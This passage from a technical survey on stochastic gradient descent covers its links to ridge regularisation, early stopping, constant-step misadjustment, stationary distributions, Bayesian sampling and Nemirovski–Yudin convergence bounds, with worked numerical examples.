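In an example with 100 training examples, 500 weights and batches of 20, the noisy flow had 1.0032 times the risk of ridge when both methods used the setting that balances bias against variance. At matched settings, the worst ratio for SGD anywhere on the path was 1.72. The noise can therefore add little risk, but this example had little noise, because the step size was about 0.0002 and each batch contained a fifth of the training set. The differences were larger with longer steps and smaller batches. The noise also moved the balance point to an earlier time, since it added variance without reducing bias.

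### Averages that reproduce ridge exactly

The filter for a fixed number of steps resembles ridge, but the two are never identical in every direction. They become identical if the number of steps is random. Suppose that before each step GD stops with probability p, so that it takes T steps with probability p(1 − p)^T. The average of (1 − ηh)^T is then p/[1 − (1 − p)(1 − ηh)], and the average fraction that GD keeps is

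1 − p/[1 − (1 − p)(1 − ηh)] = h/(h + λ), where λ = p/[η(1 − p)]

If GD on a least-squares problem starts at zero and stops with probability p before each step, its average fit is the ridge fit. The mean number of steps is (1 − p)/p, and λ is 1 divided by the product of the step size η and that mean. With η = 1 and p = 1/11, GD takes ten steps on average. It keeps an average of 0.91 of the least-squares fit in directions of curvature 1 and 0.091 in directions of curvature 0.01, the same fractions as ridge with λ = 0.1.

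In *Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent*, Neu and Rosasco (2018) used this identity without random stopping. They ran one-pass SGD and returned a weighted average of the points it visited, with weights that shrink geometrically from the earliest point to the latest. They proved that the expected value of this average converges to the ridge solution for the population risk. Standard averaging gives every point the same weight and aims at the unpenalised solution.

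The identity comes from the averaging weights, because SGD's path, averaged over random runs, is GD's path. Applying the same weights to GD's iterates gives exactly the ridge solution for the training set, without averaging over runs.

Gradient noise makes this method less accurate than its expected value suggests. When p = 1/11, about nine tenths of the weight falls on the first 25 points, so later examples do little to average out the noise. In Neu and Rosasco's risk bound, the noise term is proportional to 1/n + ηλ/2, compared with 1/n for SGD with an explicit ridge penalty and standard averaging. If λ = 1/(ηn), the noise term is 1.5 times as large. With a larger λ, the variance can exceed that of standard averaging with no penalty.

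Their method can still reduce variance when there are few examples or when some directions have very low curvature. It does so whenever the average of 1/h over all directions is more than ηn/2. It also saves computation, because a practitioner can run SGD once, store the points and compute the weighted averages for many values of λ in parallel, instead of rerunning a penalised method for each one.

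### Running to the end when the model interpolates

When a linear model has more weights than examples, many sets of weights usually fit the training set exactly. SGD and GD reach the same one if both start from zero and converge to an exact fit.

The gradient on example i is (x_i·w − y_i)x_i, a multiple of that example's input. Every step of SGD or GD therefore adds a linear combination of training inputs to w. Starting from zero, both methods can reach only weights that are linear combinations of the training inputs.

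Second, only one such combination fits every example. If two did, they would make the same training predictions, so their difference would be perpendicular to every training input. The difference would also be a combination of those inputs, and only the zero vector is both, so the two must be equal.

Third, this solution is the shortest exact fit. Any other equals it plus a vector v perpendicular to all the inputs, so its squared length is larger by ‖v‖².

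For example, suppose the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both have target 2. The weights (0, 2, 0) fit both examples and have squared length 4. The shortest exact fit is (2/3, 4/3, 2/3), with squared length about 2.67. GD from zero moves towards it in a straight line. SGD from zero with η = 1/2, alternating between the examples, visits (1, 1, 0), then (1, 1.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 1.25, 0.5), and converges to the same point. The batch noise changes only the path and vanishes at the solution.

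If both methods start at some other point, the part of the starting weights perpendicular to the inputs never changes, so both reach the exact fit closest to that point. In a linear model, the noise therefore does not affect which minimiser they reach, although it did in the earlier example where the prediction was a product of two weights.

The exact fit with the smallest norm is also the limit of ridge regression as λ shrinks to zero. Whether it predicts well depends on the distribution of the inputs. If the targets contain errors, an exact fit reproduces them, and stopping earlier can give better predictions.

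### Other convex losses

Spectral filters need the squared loss, since only then does each direction have a constant curvature. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved a looser link between early stopping and the ridge penalty for every smooth convex training loss. Let u_λ be the weights that minimise F_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². If GD starts from zero with a step size of at most 1/L, and λ = 1/(ηt), then

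‖w_t − u_λ‖ ≤ ‖w_t‖/√2

The angle between w_t and u_λ is therefore at most 45 degrees, and w_t is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as u_λ.

The proof combines two inequalities. After t steps, GD satisfies the following for every u:

F_S(w_t) + ‖w_t − u‖²/(2ηt) ≤ F_S(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt)

Now set u = u_λ and replace 1/(ηt) with λ. The second inequality holds because the penalised loss is strongly convex and has its minimum at u_λ:

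F_S(u_λ) + (λ/2)‖u_λ‖² + (λ/2)‖w_t − u_λ‖² ≤ F_S(w_t) + (λ/2)‖w_t‖²

Adding the two and cancelling common terms leaves 2‖w_t − u_λ‖² ≤ ‖w_t‖², which is the theorem.

The result is much weaker than the one for least squares, where the ridge and gradient flow weights differ by at most about 30 per cent of the ridge weights' length. It cannot be much tighter for all smooth convex losses, because the two paths can end at different minimisers. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) extends this kind of argument to mirror descent, a variant of GD that measures distance differently. The matching penalty uses that measure instead of squared length.

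Logistic regression shows how much stopping can matter. It predicts the probability of each of two labels, and when a linear model can separate the training labels perfectly, GD makes the weight vector grow without limit. Wu and colleagues studied problems where the labels are partly random but can still be separated perfectly because there are more weights than examples. The excess risk of GD goes to zero as the number of examples grows if GD stops at a suitable time, but its population risk becomes infinite if it never stops. The suitable time in their theorem depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem does not provide a rule for choosing when to stop.

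In logistic regression, early stopping and a ridge penalty do not always give similar results. Wu and colleagues showed that with two separable examples, the distance between the GD path and the ridge path can grow without limit, although extremely slowly. Under a common condition on the examples closest to the boundary between the labels, the distance instead shrinks to zero.

These results concern GD. Lin, Camoriano and Rosasco (2016), in *Generalization Properties and Implicit Regularization for Multiple Passes SGM*, had already analysed multi-pass SGD for convex losses with no penalty. For a smooth loss with bounded slope and a constant step size, they bounded the expected excess risk of the averaged weights after t steps on n examples. Leaving out constant factors, the bound is

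ηt/n + η + 1/(ηt)^β

The first term grows as the model fits the peculiarities of its training set. The last term is the part of the pattern that SGD has not yet learned. The exponent β, between 0 and 1, measures how easily short weight vectors approximate the best predictor, and equals 1 if some weight vector of finite length attains the lowest risk. The first and last terms depend only on ηt, which corresponds to 1/λ for GD. The middle term is the error added by noisy steps, and the GD inequality above has no comparable term.

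If β = ½ and n = 10,000, the first and last terms balance when ηt is about 464. A step size of 0.01 reaches that value in 4.6 passes over the data, and a step size of 0.046 reaches it in one. As n grows, the two resulting bounds shrink at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors. A practitioner can therefore regularise by choosing either the number of passes or the step size. Lin and colleagues note that cross-validation achieves this rate even when β is unknown.

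Their experiments showed the same trade-off. On 1,000 examples from Adult, a census dataset, SGD with a constant step size reached its lowest test error in fewer than 20 passes, and the error then rose markedly. In single-pass runs, the model overfitted with a step size of 1 and underfitted with a step size of 0.001.

On the full Adult dataset of 32,562 examples, Lin and colleagues compared SGD with LIBSVM, a standard package that uses an explicit penalty. One-pass SGD with a tuned constant step size misclassified 15.2 per cent of test examples, multi-pass SGD with early stopping 15.7 per cent and LIBSVM 15.3 per cent. On Ijcnn1, which has 49,990 training examples, LIBSVM misclassified 0.9 per cent, against 1.5 per cent for one-pass SGD and 4.7 per cent for multi-pass SGD. The comparison did not include GD, so it cannot separate the effect of the gradient noise from the effects of step size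 and stopping time.

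## Constant step sizes and noise that does not die out, 1976 to 2020

The bound that Lin, Camoriano and Rosasco proved for multi-pass SGD includes the step size η as a term, and running more steps does not reduce it. Near a minimum the full gradient approaches zero, but the gradient noise usually doesn't, so SGD with a constant step size keeps moving. In the 1970s, engineers who built adaptive filters worked out how much error this movement adds.

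### Misadjustment in adaptive filters

An adaptive filter predicts one signal from recent values of another and adjusts its weights as it runs. A telephone system can use one to predict an echo and subtract it from the line. The standard method, least mean squares (LMS), comes from work by Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff in 1960. After each new measurement, LMS takes one step of constant size down the gradient of that measurement's squared error, so it is one-pass SGD on a linear model.

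In *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter*, Widrow, McCool and colleagues (1976) measured the effect of fluctuating weights by the misadjustment, which is the extra mean squared error the fluctuations cause as a fraction of the lowest error any fixed weights could achieve. They found that the noise in the weights grows in proportion to both the speed of adaptation and the number of weights.

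The two-target example, with targets 0 and 2 and the loss ½(w−y)², shows where the cost comes from. Each step shrinks the distance from the minimum at w = 1 by a factor of 1 − η and then adds or subtracts η. Once the variance v of the weight has stopped changing, it must satisfy

v = (1 − η)²v + η², which gives v = η/(2 − η)

At η = 0.1 the variance is 0.053, so the weight is typically about 0.23 away from 1. The average training loss is 0.526 instead of 0.5, a misadjustment of 5.3 per cent. GD with the same step size converges to w = 1, so it has no misadjustment. With the earlier population, whose best weight is 1.4, the noise again raises the excess risk, from 0.080 to 0.106.

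SGD's last point is a weighted average of past targets. The latest target has weight η, the one before it η(1 − η), and so on. This average has the same variance as the plain mean of (2 − η)/η targets, which is 19 when η = 0.1. At that step size, SGD's last point is only as accurate as the mean of 19 examples, however many it has processed.

In least squares with single-example batches and small steps, each direction adds its own fluctuation, so the misadjustment is about η/2 times the sum of the curvatures, or ηd/2 for d weights with curvature 1. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) derives an exact formula for normally distributed inputs and steps of any size. When every direction has curvature 1, the formula gives ηd/(2 − (d + 2)η). With ten weights and η = 0.01, this is 5.3 per cent, compared with 5 per cent from the small-step approximation. At η = 0.1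 it is 125 per cent instead of 50, because fluctuations in the weights increase the prediction errors, which in turn increase the gradient noise.

Filter designers accepted the misadjustment because the best weights can change over time. A filter with steps of 1/t would respond more and more slowly to changes in the echo on the line. Widrow and McCool's analysis therefore let the best weights drift at random, which adds a second error because the filter lags behind them. This lag error is inversely proportional to the speed of adaptation. If the best weight in the two-target example takes a random step of variance q at each update, the variance of SGD's error is about η/2 + q/(2η). The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal, a condition Widrow and colleagues also derived. For q = 0.0001, the best step size is 0.01, and each part contributes 0.005.

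### The distribution that SGD settles into

When SGD uses a constant step size, the effect of its starting point fades over time. Suppose two runs on the two-target example start at w = 0 and w = 5 and draw the same examples in the same order. The noise is identical in both runs, so it cancels from their difference. With η = 0.1, that difference is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, and after 50 steps the runs are 0.026 apart.

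In the long run, then, the probability of finding SGD in any given place no longer depends on where it started or how many steps it has taken. These probabilities form its stationary distribution. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2020), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*, used the same two-run argument to prove that SGD has exactly one stationary distribution and approaches it exponentially fast when the risk is strongly convex, the single-example losses are convex and L-smooth, and η is below 2/L.

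The shape of the distribution depends on the step size. In the two-target example with η = ½, the weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. With η = 2/3, every step from a point between 0 and 2 lands in the bottom or top third of that interval, so SGD never comes near the minimum at 1. With small steps, the weight is the sum of many small pushes, so its distribution is close to normal. Pflug proved a general version of this in *Stochastic Minimization with Constant Step-Size* (1986). As Dieuleveut and colleagues describe the result, the distance from the minimum divided by √η approaches a normal distribution as η shrinks. Halving the typical distance therefore requires a quarter of the step size.

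### Averaging with a constant step size

Under the stationary distribution, a step does not change the average position. The gradient noise averages to zero, so the full gradient also averages to zero over the positions SGD visits. For a quadratic risk, the gradient is linear in w, so the average position is exactly the minimum.

Averaging the points that SGD visits therefore works for least squares without shrinking the steps. As in Polyak and Juditsky's method, the successive moves mostly cancel and the noise averages out. In the two-target example, with a start at w = 5 and η = 0.1, the average after 1,000 steps has an error of about 0.04 due to the starting point and a typical error of 0.032 due to the noise. After 100,000 steps, these are 0.0004 and 0.0032.

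Francis Bach and Eric Moulines proved in 2013 that this works for least squares with any number of weights d. Dieuleveut and colleagues' version of the bound has a variance term σ²d/n, where σ² is the noise variance of the targets, and a term ‖w*‖²/(ηn) for the starting error when SGD starts at zero. The variance term is the same as for empirical risk minimisation. Neither term contains the smallest curvature, which had caused problems for steps of 1/t.

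Later papers showed that the error due to the starting point shrinks faster, as 1/n². In a problem with ten weights, curvature 1, target noise of variance 1, a best weight vector of length 1 and η = 0.01, the variance term after 10,000 examples is 0.001. The 2013 bound on the starting error is 0.01, ten times the variance term, and the later bound is 0.0001. Like the earlier guarantees, the later ones show only that SGD can match the best fit to the data.

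### A shift towards the flatter side

When the risk is not quadratic, the average position differs from the minimum. Let m be the average of w − w*, and H and F''' the second and third derivatives of the risk at w*. Near the minimum the slope is about H(w − w*) + ½F'''(w − w*)². Averaging over the stationary distribution and setting the result to zero gives

Hm + ½F'''v = 0

For short steps v is about ηV/(2H), where V is the variance of the gradient noise at the minimum, so

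m ≈ −ηV F'''/(4H²)

If F''' is positive, the curvature increases to the right and the average shifts to the left. The average is always on the side where the risk curves less, because the full gradient pulls SGD back strongly from the steep side and weakly from the flat side. SGD therefore spends more time on the flat side. GD with the same step size has no such shift, so it is an effect of gradient noise in a convex problem.

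For example, a model might predict a count, such as the number of calls in an hour, using a Poisson distribution with average e^w. The loss on a count y is e^w − yw, apart from a constant. If the true average is 1, the population risk is F(w) = e^w − w, with its minimum at w = 0. The slope is 1.72 at w = 1 and only −0.63 at w = −1, so F is flatter on the left. The gradient on one example is e^w − y, so the noise is 1 − y, which has variance 1 at every w. Both derivatives in the formula are 1 at the minimum, so with η = 0.1 the shift is about −0.025.

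The shift is small compared with the fluctuations of single points, typically 0.22. It matters for the average of the points, whose random error falls to 0.025 after about 1,600 steps. More steps then bring little improvement. The average of the predicted counts has no such shift, because an average gradient of zero means that e^w averages exactly 1. In this model, averaging the predictions instead of the weights therefore avoids the shift.

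Dieuleveut and colleagues extended the formula to any number of weights and controlled the remaining error. After k steps, the expected error of the averaged weights is

A/k + ηΔ + terms of order η²

apart from a remainder that vanishes exponentially. A depends on the starting point. The vector Δ depends on the third derivatives of the risk and on the gradient noise at the minimum, and it is zero for quadratic risks. Pflug had obtained a similar expansion with a cruder error term, of order η^(3/2).

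The leading shift is proportional to η, so two runs of averaged SGD, one with step size η and one with 2η, are enough to remove it. Doubling the first average and subtracting the second cancels the shift, a method called Richardson–Romberg extrapolation in numerical analysis. In the Poisson example the shifts are about −0.025 and −0.05, and 2 × (−0.025) − (−0.05) = 0. If the runs use separate examples, the combination has five times the variance of a single average, but using the same examples for both makes their random errors nearly equal and avoids most of this increase. A third run with step size 4η can also remove the η² term.

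They tested this with logistic regression on 10 million simulated examples, using 4 and 12 weights. As the theory predicts, the excess risk stopped falling at a level roughly proportional to the step size η for single points and to η² for averages. The extrapolated weights reached a much lower level than either. Early in training they also did better than averaged SGD with shrinking steps, because the effect of the starting point fades faster with constant steps. Sheshukova, Belomestny and colleagues (2025), in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with the Richardson–Romberg Extrapolation*, have since extended the theory to the mean squared error of the extrapolated weights.

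### Whether the shift regularises

The bias of one-pass SGD towards the flatter side of a minimum cannot be regularisation, because the minimum is that of the population risk, and any shift away from it makes predictions worse.

Multi-pass SGD hovers around the ERM instead, so a shift could bring it closer to the best weight. Suppose the Poisson model trains repeatedly on n counts with average ȳ, so that the ERM is ln ȳ. If the counts vary about as much as a Poisson distribution implies, the formula gives a shift of −0.025 whatever ȳ is. This shift helps when ȳ is 1.2, because the ERM of 0.18 is too high, but it makes the estimate worse when ȳ is 0.8, because the ERM of −0.22 is already too low.

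On average, these losses slightly outweigh the gains. A shift of δ from the ERM gives a population risk of ȳe^δ − ln ȳ − δ. Since ȳ is 1 on average, the shift raises the expected risk by e^δ − 1 − δ, which is positive for every δ except zero. At δ = −0.025 the increase is 0.0003. In another problem the shift might point towards the best weight, but nothing in the formula for the shift makes that likely.

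The direction of the shift even depends on how one writes the model. If the weight is the predicted count r instead of its logarithm, the loss becomes r − y ln r, which is flatter on the right. With η = 0.1 and an average count of 1, the formula then gives a shift of about +0.05. The same data and model now produce predictions that are too high, whereas averaging the logarithm gave a prediction of e^(−0.025), which was too low.

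The shift also fails to shrink with more data, as a regulariser should. A ridge penalty is most useful when data are scarce, and a statistician reduces it as the data grow, but with a fixed η the shift stays the same. In the Poisson example, the ERM's typical error falls from 0.1 with 100 examples to 0.01 with 10,000, so in the larger dataset the shift is more than twice the error it would have to correct.

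### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

In 2017, Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei proposed using SGD's fluctuations for Bayesian inference, treating its stationary distribution as an approximation to the posterior. The posterior is the distribution over the weights obtained by updating a prior distribution with the data, and it shows how plausible each setting of the weights is. If the loss is a negative log-probability and the prior is flat, the posterior density is proportional to e^(−nF_S(w)).

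Near the minimum the posterior is roughly normal, with variance 1/(nH). For short steps and batches of B examples, the variance of SGD is about ηV/(2BH). The two agree when

η = 2B/(nV)

A practitioner could then run SGD with this step size, keep many of the points it visits and treat them as draws from the posterior.

The match can be poor when there are few examples. For the training set {0, 2}, the posterior has variance ½ and peaks at w = 1. SGD has variance ½ when η = 2/3, but at that step size it never visits the middle third of the interval between 0 and 2, where the posterior peaks. With 1,000 examples, half of them 0 and half 2, the matching step size is 0.002 and the distribution is nearly normal. In neural networks the noise may not average out to a nearly normal distribution. Battash and Lindenbaum (2023), in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured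 gradient noise with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

With several weights, SGD's variance also has to match the posterior's in every direction. According to Ziyin and colleagues, early work, including that of Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, assumed noise of equal strength in all directions. Under that assumption, SGD's variance in a direction of curvature h is proportional to 1/h, as the posterior's is. But in least squares the noise is stronger in steep directions, and for short steps SGD's variance is about ησ²/(2B) in every direction. Suppose n = 1,000, σ² = 1, η = 0.002 and each batch has one example. In a direction of curvature 1, SGD and the posterior both have variance 0.001. At curvature 0.01, the posterior's variance is 0.1, but SGD's is still 0.001. So SGD greatly understates the uncertainty about the weights that the data determine least. Replacing η with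 a suitable matrix of step sizes can correct this, but it requires an estimate of the noise covariance.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, adds normal noise to each SGD step. The added noise is proportional to √η, where η is the step size, while the batch noise in each step is proportional to η. The added noise therefore dominates when η is small, and it is scaled so that the spread of the iterates matches the posterior whatever the exact value of η.

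Even if the spread of the SGD iterates matched a Bayesian posterior exactly, the noise would not replace a penalty. Bayesian inference protects against overfitting partly through the prior, and a normal prior centred on zero amounts to a ridge penalty, which the user must still add to the loss. The spread around the minimum can help in a different way if one averages predictions over many iterates. Suppose a logistic model's score for an example averages 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95, and varies between iterates with a standard deviation of about 1.5. The average predicted probability is then about 0.90, which is more cautious. A single final model gets no such benefit. Neither does a linear model with squared loss, because its average prediction equals its prediction at the average weights.

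### Noise that depends on position

The Bayesian reading assumes that the noise has the same strength everywhere near the minimum. This assumption fails in an example from Ali and colleagues in which every target is zero. With one weight w and the prediction xw, each SGD step multiplies w by 1 − ηx², or by the batch average of that factor, so with small enough steps w converges to zero with probability one. If the noise were constant, w would instead keep a variance of η/(2B) indefinitely.

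With two inputs, 1 and 2, batches of one and η = 0.1, each step multiplies w by 0.9 or 0.6. A run that starts at w = 1 and draws each input ten times reaches 0.002 after 20 steps, and GD reaches 0.003. The constant-noise model predicts that SGD keeps fluctuating about 0.22 from the solution, w = 0. If the targets have noise of variance 1, the posterior variance is 0.2, but the variance of SGD's iterates shrinks to zero. Treating them as posterior samples would therefore imply complete certainty about a weight that two examples cannot determine exactly.

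SGD noise also vanishes at the solution whenever a model interpolates, because the gradient for each example is then zero. In the linear model that Ziyin and colleagues studied, with random errors in the targets, part of the noise is proportional to the variance of those errors, and the rest grows with the spread of the weights. Without target errors, both parts vanish at the solution. Adding a ridge penalty brings the noise back, because the penalised minimum no longer fits the examples exactly.

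For that penalised problem, they showed that with infinitely many examples and no errors in the targets, the lowest test loss at some large step sizes requires a negative ridge penalty, which pushes the weights away from zero. They took this as a sign that a large step size already regularises too much.

A negative penalty can also help full-batch GD, which has no batch noise. If the curvature is 1 and η = 2.1, each GD step multiplies the distance to the minimum by −1.1, so GD diverges. A penalty of −0.1 lowers the curvature to 0.9, and GD then converges, though to a weight 11 per cent too large. The penalty helps here by keeping the steps stable, so the result does not show that batch noise shrinks the weights.

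## Learning in any number of dimensions from one pass, 1979 to 2009

SGD with a constant step size never stops fluctuating, but anyone who knows the number of examples n in advance can choose a step size that keeps the resulting error small. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin worked this out in the Soviet Union in the late 1970s. Their book *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization* appeared in Russian in 1979 and in English in 1983. They showed that one pass of SGD over n examples, followed by averaging, has an excess risk of order 1/√n however many weights the model has, and that no method can do better in the worst case.

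The older limit laws relied on the curvature of the risk near its minimum. Nemirovski and Yudin assumed only that the risk is convex and the gradients are bounded. Their theorem therefore covers losses with kinks, such as |w − y|. At a kink, SGD can use any subgradient, the slope of a line that touches the graph there and never rises above it.

### The bound and its proof

Let w* be a weight vector with the lowest population risk, and let D be its distance from the starting point. Let G² be an upper limit on the average squared length of a single-example gradient. If SGD takes n steps of size η on n fresh examples, the average w̄ of the points it visits satisfies

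E[F(w̄)] − F(w*) ≤ D²/(2ηn) + ηG²/2

The first term comes from starting in the wrong place, and the second from taking steps of finite size. Their sum is smallest at η = D/(G√n), where it equals DG/√n.

The proof resembles Robbins and Monro's, since it follows the squared distance to w*. This version is close to the one that Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, trace back to Nemirovski and Yudin. Expanding the square in one SGD step with gradient g_t gives

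‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² = ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η g_t·(w_t − w*) + η²‖g_t‖²

Now take the expectation given the past, that is, given all the examples before step t. These fix w_t, and the new example is independent of them, so

E[g_t | past] = ∇F(w_t)

Only this line of the proof requires each example to be fresh. On a second pass, w_t already depends on the example SGD is about to use, so the line can fail.

Convexity links the slope to the risk. The graph of F never falls below its tangent at w_t, so ∇F(w_t)·(w_t − w*) is at least F(w_t) − F(w*). Writing a_t for the expected squared distance at step t, we get

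2η E[F(w_t) − F(w*)] ≤ a_t − a_{t+1} + η²G²

Adding these inequalities over all n steps cancels every squared distance except the first and the last. The first is D², and dropping the last only loosens the bound. The right-hand side is therefore at most D² + nη²G², and dividing by 2ηn bounds the average excess risk of the points SGD visited. Because F is convex, the risk at the average point is no larger than the average of the risks, so the same bound holds there.

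With D = 1, G = 1 and n = 10,000, the best step size is 0.01, and the bound is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01. A step ten times too long or too short raises it to about 0.05. Steps of 1/t can do much worse. Nemirovski and colleagues give the example of minimising w²/10 from w = 1 without noise, where steps of 1/t still leave the weight at about 0.014 after a billion steps.

The bound can be close to the actual excess risk. Suppose the target is again 2 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, but the loss is |w − y|, so the best weight is 2. Starting from 0 with 10,000 examples, D is 2, G is 1, the best step size is 0.02 and the bound is 0.02. Each step moves the weight up by 0.02 with probability 0.7 and down by 0.02 otherwise, so SGD needs about 250 steps to reach 2. Those steps add about 0.010 to the excess risk of the averaged weight, and later fluctuation adds about 0.006, for a total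 of about 0.016.

The number of weights d does not appear in the proof. For a linear model with loss |w·x − y|, the gradient is x or −x, so if no input is longer than 1, G is 1 for ten weights and for ten million. The ERM's rate for least squares, d times the noise variance divided by n, is useless when d is larger than n. But the dimension-free bound shrinks more slowly, and halving it takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many.

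The bound can still depend on the dimension through D and G. If each of d weights has to move a distance of 1, D is √d, and the bound becomes G√(d/n).

### Why no method does better

A problem with a single weight shows that the 1/√n rate cannot be improved. Suppose the target y is +1 or −1, the loss is |w − y|, and one of the two values is slightly more likely, with probability ½ + δ. The best weight is the more likely value. A weight w between −1 and 1 has excess risk 2δ(1 − w) if +1 is more likely and 2δ(1 + w) if −1 is. These add up to 4δ for every such w, so no weight does well in both cases. A learner therefore has to work out from the data which value is more likely.

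With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.0025, the expected number of +1s is 5,025 in one case and 4,975 in the other, while the standard deviation of the count is 50. Even the best possible test is wrong 31 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer adds 4δ = 0.01 to the risk. Every method therefore has an expected excess risk of at least 0.0031 in one of the two cases. SGD starting from 0 has D = 1 and G = 1, so its expected excess risk is guaranteed to be at most 0.01, about three times the lower limit.

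The hard problem changes with n, because if δ stays at 0.0025 while the number of examples grows to a million, the two cases become easy to tell apart. The lower bound rules out a better guarantee that covers all convex problems, but a method can still be much faster on a particular one.

With d weights, the argument uses d coins, one per weight. Bach, Cui and Hamidouche (2016), in *Statistical machine learning and convex optimization*, sketch a version in which each example reveals one toss of a randomly chosen coin. After n examples, each coin gets about n/d tosses, so a learner cannot detect biases much smaller than √(d/n). If every weight can range between −1 and 1, the excess risk is then of order √(d/n), which matches the upper bound for D = √d. Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues (2010), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization*,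 proved a general theorem of this kind, in which the lower bound depends on the shape of the region the weights can occupy. If each weight instead ranges between −1/√d and 1/√d, the region fits inside a ball of radius 1, and the excess risk shrinks by a factor of √d to order 1/√n, which does not depend on d.

*Mirror Descent Algorithms for Large-Scale Deterministic and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Nemirovski, 2012) shows that when the loss can have kinks and there are at least as many weights as steps, the error of any method that receives exact gradients can be as large as 0.01DG/√t after t steps. In this setting, removing the noise by running GD on the population risk gives no better rate per step than SGD.

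### What limits the weights

Because the objective contains no penalty and the theorem does not restrict the weights to any region, something else must stop SGD from overfitting 10,000 examples with ten million weights.

The proof gives part of the answer. The excess risk of each point is never negative, so each step adds at most η²G² to the expected squared distance from w*. After n steps with η = D/(G√n), the expected squared distance is at most D² + D² = 2D². The weights therefore typically stay within about 1.4D of w* and about 2.4D of the starting point. In the example with n = 10,000, steps that all pointed the same way could have carried them 100D. Srebro and Tewari (2010) note in *Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning* that SGD on fresh examples needs no projection, which pulls the weights back into a bounded region after each step. When SGD reuses examples, the standard guarantee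 does need such a limit.

The step size and the number of examples limit how far SGD can move. For GD, the product of the step size η and the number of steps acts like 1/λ in ridge regression. By that analogy, one-pass SGD with n = 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.01 corresponds to λ = 1/(ηn) = 0.01. With a million examples, the best step size falls to 0.001, but ηn rises to 1,000, so λ falls to 0.001. The implied regularisation therefore weakens as the data grow, as an explicit penalty normally would.

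A penalty also appears inside each step. The SGD update is the exact solution of a small problem:

w_{t+1} = the w that minimises g_t·w + ‖w − w_t‖²/(2η)

Setting the derivative to zero gives g_t + (w − w_t)/η = 0, which rearranges to the usual update. The first part of the problem is a linear approximation to the loss, accurate only near w_t, and the second part keeps w close to w_t. Srebro and Tewari summarise the idea as "don't go too far", and John Duchi writes in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Optimization* that "we regularize progress". This penalty measures distance from the current point, which moves at every step, so it differs from a ridge penalty on the final weights.

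GD solves the same small problem at each step, with the full gradient in place of g_t, and has the same bound if it takes n steps on the population risk. Gradient noise therefore weakens the restraint rather than supplying it, because the variance of the noise is part of G² and so adds to the distance the weights may move.

### Changing the distance

Squared length is only one way to measure how far a step goes. Mirror descent, which Nemirovski introduced in 1979, allows others. It starts from a strongly convex function h and replaces ½‖w − v‖² with the Bregman divergence

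D_h(w, v) = h(w) − h(v) − ∇h(v)·(w − v)

The Bregman divergence D_h(w, v) is the gap at w between h and its tangent at v. Each step of mirror descent chooses the w that minimises g_t·w + D_h(w, w_t)/η. If h is ½‖w‖², the divergence is half the squared distance, and mirror descent is ordinary SGD. In general, nearly the same proof gives the bound, with the divergence in place of the squared distance.

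Suppose the weights are positive and add up to 1, as when a model mixes the predictions of d experts. A natural choice for h is then Σ w_i ln w_i. The update multiplies each weight by e^(−ηg_i), where g_i is that weight's entry in the gradient, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. With η = 0.1 and g_i = 1, a weight of 0.5 and a weight of 0.001 both shrink by about 10 per cent before rescaling, whereas ordinary SGD would subtract 0.1 from each.

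Suppose every entry of the gradient lies between −1 and 1, and both methods start from equal weights. For ordinary SGD, the gradient can be as long as √d, and the guarantee is about √(d/n). For mirror descent with this h, the guarantee is √(2 ln(d)/n). With 10,000 experts and 10,000 examples, SGD's guarantee is about 1, which is useless, and mirror descent's is 0.043.

This advantage depends on the shape of the set that contains the weights. Nemirovski notes that when the weights lie in an ordinary ball, a method designed for the expert problem can be up to about √(d/ln d) times worse than SGD. When they lie in a box, no choice of h removes the dependence on the dimension, as the lower bound of √(d/n) already implied.

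Choosing h therefore means deciding which solutions the method should reach in few steps, much like choosing a penalty. Srebro and Tewari present mirror descent this way, as a method for getting the benefits of regularisers other than squared length in one pass. Like the choice of step size, the choice of h applies equally to a noiseless method.

### What the noise costs

In the basic bound, G² has to cover both the squared full gradient and the noise variance. In the example with loss |w − y|, every single-example gradient is +1 or −1 when w is between 0 and 2, so its square is 1. The full gradient is −0.4, which contributes 0.16, and the noise contributes the other 0.84. Averaging more examples per step could remove only the noise's 0.84.

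For a smooth risk, the two parts separate. Suppose F is L-smooth, its gradient is zero at w*, and a single-example gradient has variance at most σ². Then the squared length of the full gradient is at most 2L times the excess risk. If η is at most 1/(2L), the reduction in distance at each step is large enough to absorb that part, and only the noise is left. With T steps and batches of B fresh examples, the proof gives

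E[F(w̄)] − F(w*) ≤ D²/(ηT) + ησ²/B

With the best allowed step size, the right-hand side is at most 2LD²/T + 2Dσ/√(BT). Nemirovski gives a bound of the same form for Mirror Prox, a relative of mirror descent that uses two gradients per step. The noise term in his bound has a larger constant.

The gradient variance appears in the bound only in a positive term, which larger batches shrink, so in this theory removing noise while keeping the number of steps fixed never makes the guarantee worse. With D, L and σ all equal to 1, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.065 with batches of one, 0.008 with batches of 100, and 0.002 with no noise.

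The comparison changes when the number of examples is fixed, because larger batches then mean fewer steps. With 10,000 examples, the noise term is 0.02 for every batch size. The other term is 0.0002 for batches of one and 0.02 for batches of 100, so the bound about doubles, from 0.02 to 0.04. Small batches give a smaller bound here because they allow more steps, which a reader could easily mistake for a benefit of noise.

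### Into machine learning

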